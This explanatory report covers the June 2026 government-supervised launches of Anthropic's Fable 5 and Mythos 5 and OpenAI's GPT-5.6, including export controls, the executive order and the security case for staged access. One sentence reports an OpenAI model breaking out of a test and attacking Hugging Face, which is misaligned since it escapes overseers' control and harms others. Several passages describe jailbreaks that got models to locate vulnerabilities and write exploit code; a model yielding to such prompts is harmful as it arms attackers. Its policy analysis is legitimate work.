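# Restricting access to advanced AI models during government-supervised releases: the objections of developers and industry, and the security case

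## What a government-supervised release is, and how two were carried out in June 2026

A government-supervised release is the launch of an AI model in which a government tests the model, influences the timing or has a say in who gets access first. In June 2026 the US government intervened in the launches of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies. Officials worried that the models would be used for hacking, because they were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to attack them. Anthropic shut down two models three days after launching them, because the Commerce Department had forbidden it to serve any foreign national without a licence. OpenAI at first opened its models only to about 20 customers whom officials had approved.

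Both restrictions ended within three weeks. By then OpenAI had objected, in its announcement *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that this kind of process kept the best tools from the software developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who needed them. Anthropic and many security specialists had also protested.

### Frontier models and staged releases

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release. The frontier models of 2026 are general tools, and a customer can use the same one to rewrite an old program, read a balance sheet or help design a protein. Anthropic and OpenAI run theirs on computers that they own or rent. Customers send requests over the internet through either a chat application or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. After the launch, the company can therefore still turn a customer away,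 monitor for suspicious requests or switch the model off within hours. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's files, which anyone can then run and nobody can withdraw.

General availability is the point at which any ordinary customer can use a model. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and to wider groups later. Developers do this for both commercial and safety reasons. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, it planned to add subscribers in steps because it could not predict demand and might run short of computing capacity. On the safety side, a small first group lets the developer find faults in its protections while few people can abuse them, and it can give the people who maintain important software a head start on repairs. A staged release becomes government-supervised when officials help test the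 model, set the schedule or choose who gets access.

### Flaws, attacks and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse. For example, a program might set aside memory for a fifty-character name but never check the length of what a user types. A user who types five hundred characters would overwrite the adjacent memory, and a skilled attacker could fill it with their own instructions. An exploit is code that abuses such a flaw. The software's maker can fix a flaw it knows about by releasing a corrected version, called a patch, but this protects only those who install it. A flaw the maker doesn't yet know about is called a "zero-day". Web browsers and other well-defended programs have several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits, one for each layer.

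Defenders need most of the same skills as attackers. To repair a program, an engineer first has to find the flaw, and often writes a small exploit to prove that the flaw is real and, later, that the patch has fixed it. An attacker also looks for flaws and writes exploits, so the wording of a request seldom reveals which of the two is asking. For this reason Anthropic described much advanced use of its models as "dual use", meaning that a question useful to a security professional could be dangerous coming from someone else. Listing the flaws in a piece of code is everyday maintenance, but a request for a complete attack, from reconnaissance to movement through a victim's network, is much harder to explain innocently. Most of the argument about where to draw the line concerns requests between these two.

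Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The safeguards OpenAI described for GPT-5.6, its June 2026 model family, are typical. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones. Separate automated systems called classifiers check each answer as the model produces it, and in higher-risk cases the answer may pause until a larger model has reviewed the conversation. A warning can also lead to a review of the whole account, since a pattern of requests over several weeks reveals more than any single request. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 were similar, except that when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice.

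Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets them to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This band, which it calls the safety margin, was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and that hindered people doing legitimate security work. At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions across all users, but the share must have been far higher for people who work in security.

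A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how much different jailbreaks unlock. Anthropic sorts them into three grades. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, which the classifiers would have blocked out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic has said that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aims instead to make the serious ones slow and expensive to find, and to catch them through monitoring before anyone uses them on a large scale. This classification favours the developer's case, but an official deciding whether a model is safe enough may see any successful bypass as a sign that worse ones exist.

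### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and chose on its own initiative to release it in stages. It shared the model only with invited companies and institutions, through a programme named Project Glasswing, and warned that the model's ability to find vulnerabilities made wider distribution too risky (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

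*Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that soon after the warning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later gave a more critical account, quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though Sacks conceded there was "some truth to it". Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The company had sought limits on military use of its models, contract talks with the Pentagon had broken down, and in March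 the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk.

The government did have a way to examine models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests frontier models for national security risks. It had announced testing and research agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and, MeriTalk reported, had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which NIST published on 5 May 2026, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provided for evaluations before deployment. By the middle of May, five of the main American developers had therefore agreed to let officials test their models, but they had no settled procedure for the weeks between a worrying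 test result and a public launch.

An executive order was meant to fill that gap. Trump planned to sign it in the Oval Office on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called the event off. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, wrote that he cancelled hours before the ceremony and noted reports that Sacks had raised concerns. Politico published a leaked draft of the order the next day. Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

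BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order allows 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult, where the draft had them go directly to the director of NIST. Within two weeks the Secretary was the most important official in the affair, although he acted under a different law. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks had delayed the order without winning the argument, since the president signed "practically the same document" anyway.

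### The release provisions, step by step

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with the defence of government networks. Section 3, on the release of models, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a procedure: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA looks after its civilian networks.

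The procedure starts with a classified benchmarking process, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can hack. The agencies must develop this process and set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Outsiders cannot check that threshold because the process is classified. Developers may learn the results "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to share.

The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, then decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and others. CAISI, the body with the testing agreements, has no named role in the decision. Section 3 involves it only indirectly, by requiring the drafting agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of NIST.

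For a covered model, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Public release comes later still, and the order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer who followed every step could therefore wait a good deal longer than a month to reach ordinary customers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, also read the order as putting government access first, followed by a narrow release instead of an immediate public one. Many accounts simplified this sequence. O'Brien, for instance, wrote of vetting for up to a month before public release.

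The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and hospitals. The order sets no criteria for the choice and provides no appeal for an organisation left off the list. Another provision directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, which suggests that the drafters had these organisations in mind as well as the large technology firms.

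All of this is voluntary. Section 3 ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a post on the day of the signing, the White House wrote that it was not overseeing all new models, because that "level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, noted that the order includes no penalty for a developer that stays out, but warned that such a developer might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

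The bar on licensing limits only what officials can claim section 3 allows them to do. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers that Congress has given to departments in other laws. One of those powers is control over exports, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 9 June to 1 July

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the general public with the strong safeguards described above. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners to replace Mythos Preview. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, so the safety of the public launch depended on Fable 5's safeguards.

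Anthropic reported that, in its testing of those safeguards, outside hackers working for a reward had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short trial. The US government had also taken part in the testing, so officials already knew the model existed when they were surprised three days later.

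At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The order included "deemed exports", the export-law term for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. It therefore covered an Indian engineer working in San Francisco, for example, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

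The letter was an export-control directive known as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before applied such controls to an AI model itself or to its use over the internet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to have the directive struck down.

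Lutnick's letter did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic later confirmed that the letter was prompted by a report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main supplier of computing. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, leading it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic maintained that other available models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that this was a poor reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

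This account comes from the party with the most to lose from the opposite conclusion. Administration officials instead held that Amazon had raised a concern and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a technically modest finding can still worry officials who think the company has brushed it aside.

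The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, including Americans. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. An online service knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Verification was even harder for business accounts, since one account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. Because each mistake risked penalties, disabling the models for everyone was the only safe option. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

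Two weeks of talks followed. Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that nearly 150 security specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed out of the negotiations over the models. People familiar with the negotiations told Wingrove and Metz that his absence had helped to reduce friction.

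On Friday 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", but he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the less dangerous model because it had safeguards, stayed offline.

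Releasing Mythos 5, which had no safeguards, while holding back Fable 5, which had them, followed from the government's concern. The users of Mythos 5 were known organisations that officials could check one by one. Anyone with an email address could use Fable 5, so the government had only the model's classifiers to rely on, and the Amazon report had called those into question. Wingrove and Metz similarly inferred that officials remained wary of making the underlying technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits in place.

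The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look actively for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short of these commitments.

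There was a technical condition in practice, too. Working with the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Customers thus got back a somewhat more restrictive product than the one they had lost. In the same post the company made promises of its own that reached further than this one dispute:

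- earlier access for government testers to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them
- quick notice to the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Access to Mythos 5 was not fully restored when the legal controls ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the rest of the Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, but on 30 June it was still coordinating with the government about widening access to them.

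### GPT-5.6: 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI proceeded more quietly. It had been showing the government its next family of models, GPT-5.6, for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. The family consisted of Sol, the strongest model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI rated Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing.

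On Wednesday 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. News of a formal request came out the next day. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, while the administration built its testing framework. A person familiar with the matter said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had acted on Fable 5 after customers already had access to the model.

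OpenAI complied and launched the preview on Friday 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. About 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name, got access through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI's announcement described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while press reports described them as customers the government had approved. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI put forward names and the government gave feedback. By that account, OpenAI's phrase is accurate but leaves out the government's feedback.

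OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch. It had not expected such tight restrictions, with the government approving each customer and only about 20 at the start, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and described it as a short-term step towards a wide release within weeks.

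OpenAI's test results help explain how officials and the company could disagree about the same model. In trials on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, OpenAI found that Sol could identify bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working chain by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell below the "critical" level in the company's own risk framework. It conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way someone might combine the model with other tools. A preview period was also useful to OpenAI because it wanted to learn whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, and because outside experts were still trying to break them.

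CAISI ran more tests in the following days, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that all three models would launch that Thursday. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) confirmed that they became generally available on 9 July, which was 13 days after the preview began.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cited a source who described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected to the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official wrote, adding that the companies alone choose when to release a model and how widely. The official cited the June order's bar on mandatory licensing and described all tests and meetings as voluntary.

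This is legally true of OpenAI, which was under no directive and could have refused, but not of Anthropic, which needed a licence for 18 days. When the controls on Fable 5 were lifted, Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. OpenAI described its own participation as voluntary, though it made that choice within two weeks of its chief rival's newest products disappearing from the market overnight. It is hard to judge from outside how free the choice was.

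Neither release followed the procedure that Executive Order 14409 called for, because it did not yet exist in June. The agencies had not finished the classified test, and the voluntary framework was not ready until August and was not published. Officials used some of the order's ideas early, notably the trusted partners, and in Anthropic's case they also used a legal power from outside the order. The table compares the three restrictions.

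| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra, Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control directive of 12 June, under the Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | The same directive | None; a request from two White House offices |
| Who was cut off | By law, all foreign nationals; in practice, every user | By law, all foreign nationals; in practice, every Glasswing partner | Everyone except about 20 approved companies at the start; no one lost a model already in use |
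| For how long | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July | About two weeks for more than 100 listed US institutions; longer for other partners | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July |
| How it ended | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added a classifier and gave undertakings; it may reimpose them | Partial exemption on 26 June, controls lifted on 30 June; talks on wider access continued | General availability after further CAISI tests; the White House denied that it had given permission |

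## The security case for admitting a few users first

Supporters of staged access accept that the same model helps both attackers and defenders, but they want defenders to get it first. If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, an attacker can use a newly found flaw immediately, while a defender still has to write a patch, test it and persuade people to install it. Admitting a small group of defenders first gives them a head start on this work.

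In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended government policy by telling a security conference that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). He blamed the weaknesses in those systems on decades of neglect and said AI had only exposed them. He argued that governments now had to fix them before the technology caught up, and keep it from adversaries in the meantime.

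Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that he expected access to new models to come in tiers, with the government and leading American companies first, other companies next and then perhaps close allies. He said governments already treat their most advanced weapons technology this way. He also thought AI could eventually give defenders the advantage in cybersecurity, provided that companies used it to test their products before selling them and the United States kept a long lead over China.

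### The argument and its premises

Pieced together from what its supporters have said, the argument has five premises:

1. The new model makes attacks on software cheaper.
2. An attacker needs only one open flaw, while a defender has to close them all.
3. Nobody can undo the harm after a successful attack.
4. A delay of a few weeks costs the excluded users little.
5. During the delay, the first users can repair the systems that matter most.

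The conclusion is that a developer should admit a small group first and everyone else later.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the model makes attacks easier and whether a small group of users can fix enough vulnerabilities in a few weeks. Both are empirical questions. Answering the first requires testing the model and finding out what attackers can already do with their existing tools.

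An attacker needs only one flaw, and the chance of finding one grows with the number of computers. Suppose a hospital group has 300 computers and each has a 1% chance of missing a particular patch. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one computer is unpatched is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A tool that searches for flaws quickly and cheaply is therefore very useful to an attacker, even against a careful organisation.

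However, one vulnerable computer rarely leads straight to a catastrophe. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), lists three attacks that the company considers potentially catastrophic: a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banks. Each requires several successful steps, and OpenAI judged that existing groups lack the skills, staff or money to complete one. Safeguards therefore have several chances to stop an attack, which weakens the case for limiting access to a few users.

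The claim that harm is irreversible is easy to support. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot retrieve stolen medical records or delete exploits that attackers have already written with the model's help.

The harm from a delay depends partly on the facts and partly on whose losses are judged to count. Supporters reason like people buying insurance. A delay with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $10 billion loss is worth $10 million, even though it will probably prevent nothing. But Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people, and at that scale a loss of a few cents per user would cancel the benefit. A two-week preview is much easier to defend on these grounds than an open-ended restriction.

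### Four aims that call for different restrictions

Supporters often mention several aims together, although a restriction that serves one may do nothing for another. Roytburg and Nolan, for instance, described the limits on GPT-5.6 as an attempt to keep its abilities from both "bad actors" and hostile states.

Keeping a tool from criminals requires checking each customer and what they ask the model to do. A nationality rule helps little, because it would admit American criminals and exclude Canadian hospitals. A delay also does little by itself, since criminals can sign up as soon as the model is generally available. It works better to give everyone the model but permanently limit its most dangerous functions to vetted users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme does this by giving verified security workers looser settings while continuing to monitor them. The company designed the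 safeguards for other users partly to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets.

Rival states have more money and patience than most criminals, and they can work through front companies. Export controls suit this threat because they let officials name particular countries, companies and uses. McGuire wanted to limit access for Chinese companies anywhere in the world, arguing that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research. Officials also worry about distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported that in July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to build its K3 model. A short list of approved customers makes distillation harder,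 but only until general release. Since few people expect the rivalry with China to end soon, the aim of keeping American models from Chinese laboratories can justify restrictions with no end date.

If government and critical systems are to be repaired first, early users should be chosen for the systems they maintain. They should include the makers of browsers and operating systems and the operators of power grids and banks. Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and arrange repairs, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Restricting access helps only if the early users have the model and use the time to make repairs. The June directive worked against this aim for two weeks, because the shutdown that followed took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were meant to make the repairs.

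Admitting a few users first gives the developer time to test its safeguards. Skilled attackers have to try to break them, and ordinary users have to do ordinary work so that the developer can see what the safeguards block by mistake. Neither role depends on nationality. OpenAI's results show that such testing can help strengthen safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks using the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search. The safeguards cut that to 10%, and further fixes cut it to zero. These figures cover one known attack, and a new one might succeed more often.

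A small group of users cannot find everything a model can do, as Schneider pointed out in the same interview. An air force knows what a fighter jet can do years before anyone decides which countries may buy it, but a model that a thousand people have tested can still do things its developer did not expect when many more get access. This is a good reason to widen access in steps, but it also means that no preview can prove a model safe for everyone.

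### What alarmed officials about Fable 5

The government did not at first explain its directive publicly. On 18 June, six days after the shutdown, members of Congress wrote to ask for its reasons, according to material from Rep. Liccardo's office. Most of what is known comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, a post by presidential adviser David Sacks, and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

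The immediate cause was the report from Amazon. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to warn that a jailbreak its researchers had found threatened national security. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Sacks replied that any way around Fable's guardrails was serious, because only those guardrails kept the public from using the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos.

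Officials also feared Chinese access. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Because the letter described a future risk, it doesn't confirm the suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

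There was already some reason to doubt that limiting access to a few users would keep others out. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to access the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

A third reason concerned the government's own defences. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the national security apparatus was "hardened", which might take a few weeks. Officials did not apply this reasoning to other models then on sale, because they judged that none exceeded Mythos's level. Any future model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

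In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, defended the directive before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI carried out such assessments. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government of its plans for Fable several times before the launch, and that officials had not objected. If so, Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with the timing, because the most obvious new information between 9 and 12 June was the warning from Amazon and the other companies.

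The reasons for the controls also implied different conditions for ending them. Anthropic could block a known jailbreak within weeks, but the government was responsible for securing its own networks, and dealing with a suspected Chinese user required better checks on customers. The Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. According to Axios, the department said it had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong hands, and found the safeguards appropriate. It did not say that the government had finished securing its networks.

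### What OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 showed

OpenAI's internal rules on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, include two levels called High and Critical. The company rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and none Critical.

The main evidence came from OpenAI's VulnLMP test. OpenAI gave Sol, the strongest of the three, the source code of widely used and well-defended programs, including browsers, and let it search for flaws over several days. Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program. The older GPT-5.5 had used one flaw only to cause a crash, but Sol turned it into a building block for an attack. Sol did not complete an exploit, which OpenAI attributed to poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort and how to turn a crash into control.

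Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Sol on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine in the hardest category. It found serious flaws, including one that let users with read-only access to a widely used database change or delete its contents. However, Irregular rated Sol overall as equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, and GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws.

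These results give the security case only moderate support. The model could find real, dangerous flaws in widely used software, but in Irregular's tests it seemed to add little to what GPT-5.5 could already do. OpenAI judged broad access a "net positive" for now, but warned that the advantage its models gave defenders might narrow. It still chose a phased release, partly because it was unsure what its thresholds might miss. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist version, High but not Critical as well.

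### The answer to the charge of overreach

Supporters of the June directive say the government acted only after Anthropic rejected a milder solution. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. He denied that the controls were linked to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Senior officials described the controls to Politico as a last resort after hours of talks, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

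A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. It is unclear from the two accounts whether Anthropic had a fair chance to comply before the letter arrived that evening.

Anthropic's own conduct gives supporters a better argument. The company had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and it has said that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments". It objected that this power should come from a law with a fair and transparent procedure. McGuire thought the risks were real but also disliked the execution. He said such drastic controls would be warranted against an actively hostile company, but otherwise the two sides should fix the problem together as fast as possible.

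Kessler told Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government, according to Swift (2026) in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the June executive order's process, which is formally voluntary.

### Who should decide

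Supporters of staged access disagree about who should control it. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes leaving decisions such as the NSA's ruling on covered models to intelligence agencies alone, although in *Locked Down* he calls the case for security controls "too good on the substance" to attack directly. He argues that once test results are classified, the agencies can claim that only they understand the danger, and nobody outside can check. They could also delay a release by prolonging the review, without formally blocking it.

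Leicht would give civilian bodies such as CAISI a lasting role and have Congress pass the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that provides for independent evaluators. He thinks many people who work on AI safety share his preference. They were glad that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. McGuire, who is more comfortable with the security agencies, would have the NSA and CISA stress-test models together with the companies, under rules that everyone knows in advance.

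Cairncross prefers cooperation with industry to formal regulation. In October, Starks reported, he warned that once government enters the field, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly" and struggles to stop. His office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. Anthropic wants a statute that would bind officials as well as developers, but Kessler told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

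## Objections from AI companies, software developers and business customers

OpenAI objected to the government's access process while complying with it. In its 26 June announcement of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default". It said the process was keeping the best tools from individual users, developers, enterprises, people who defend computer systems, and partners abroad. OpenAI complied because it thought a short preview was the surest way to a wide release, and because it wanted to work out a procedure with the administration that both could use again.

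Chief executive Sam Altman had told staff much the same in a memo the day before. He wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" and that OpenAI had told them this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone*, which drew on a report in The Information. OpenAI did not object to staggered releases in general. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reported that the company had shown officials its own plan for one earlier that week.

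Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block a dangerous release, but it publicly objected to the evidence and procedure behind the June directive. It wrote on 12 June that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every model on the market has some narrow jailbreak. It apologised to its customers in the same statement. When the controls ended, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that treats all frontier developers equally and lets users know in advance what access they can count on.

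Some customers complained that they had lost a model they were already using, and others that they could not plan without a launch date. Critics also feared that approved companies would get ahead of their rivals, and that AI developers would put their effort into pleasing officials.

### Losing a model already in use

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers, sued the federal government on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained" (quoted in The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Some of Legion's programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so the directive would have cut them off even if Anthropic had found a way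 to keep serving Americans. According to Gizmodo, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop officials from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

The word "existential" is hard to justify because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. Legion must have built its platform on older models, which Anthropic kept running. Legion's rivals lost Fable at the same time, which weakens the point about competitive ground. That point would have been much stronger if Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, because a rival with an all-American staff would then have kept the model. The law firm Steptoe also doubted that Fable would soon appear in most legal software, given its price. Harvey, a legal AI product, had just added the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 instead.

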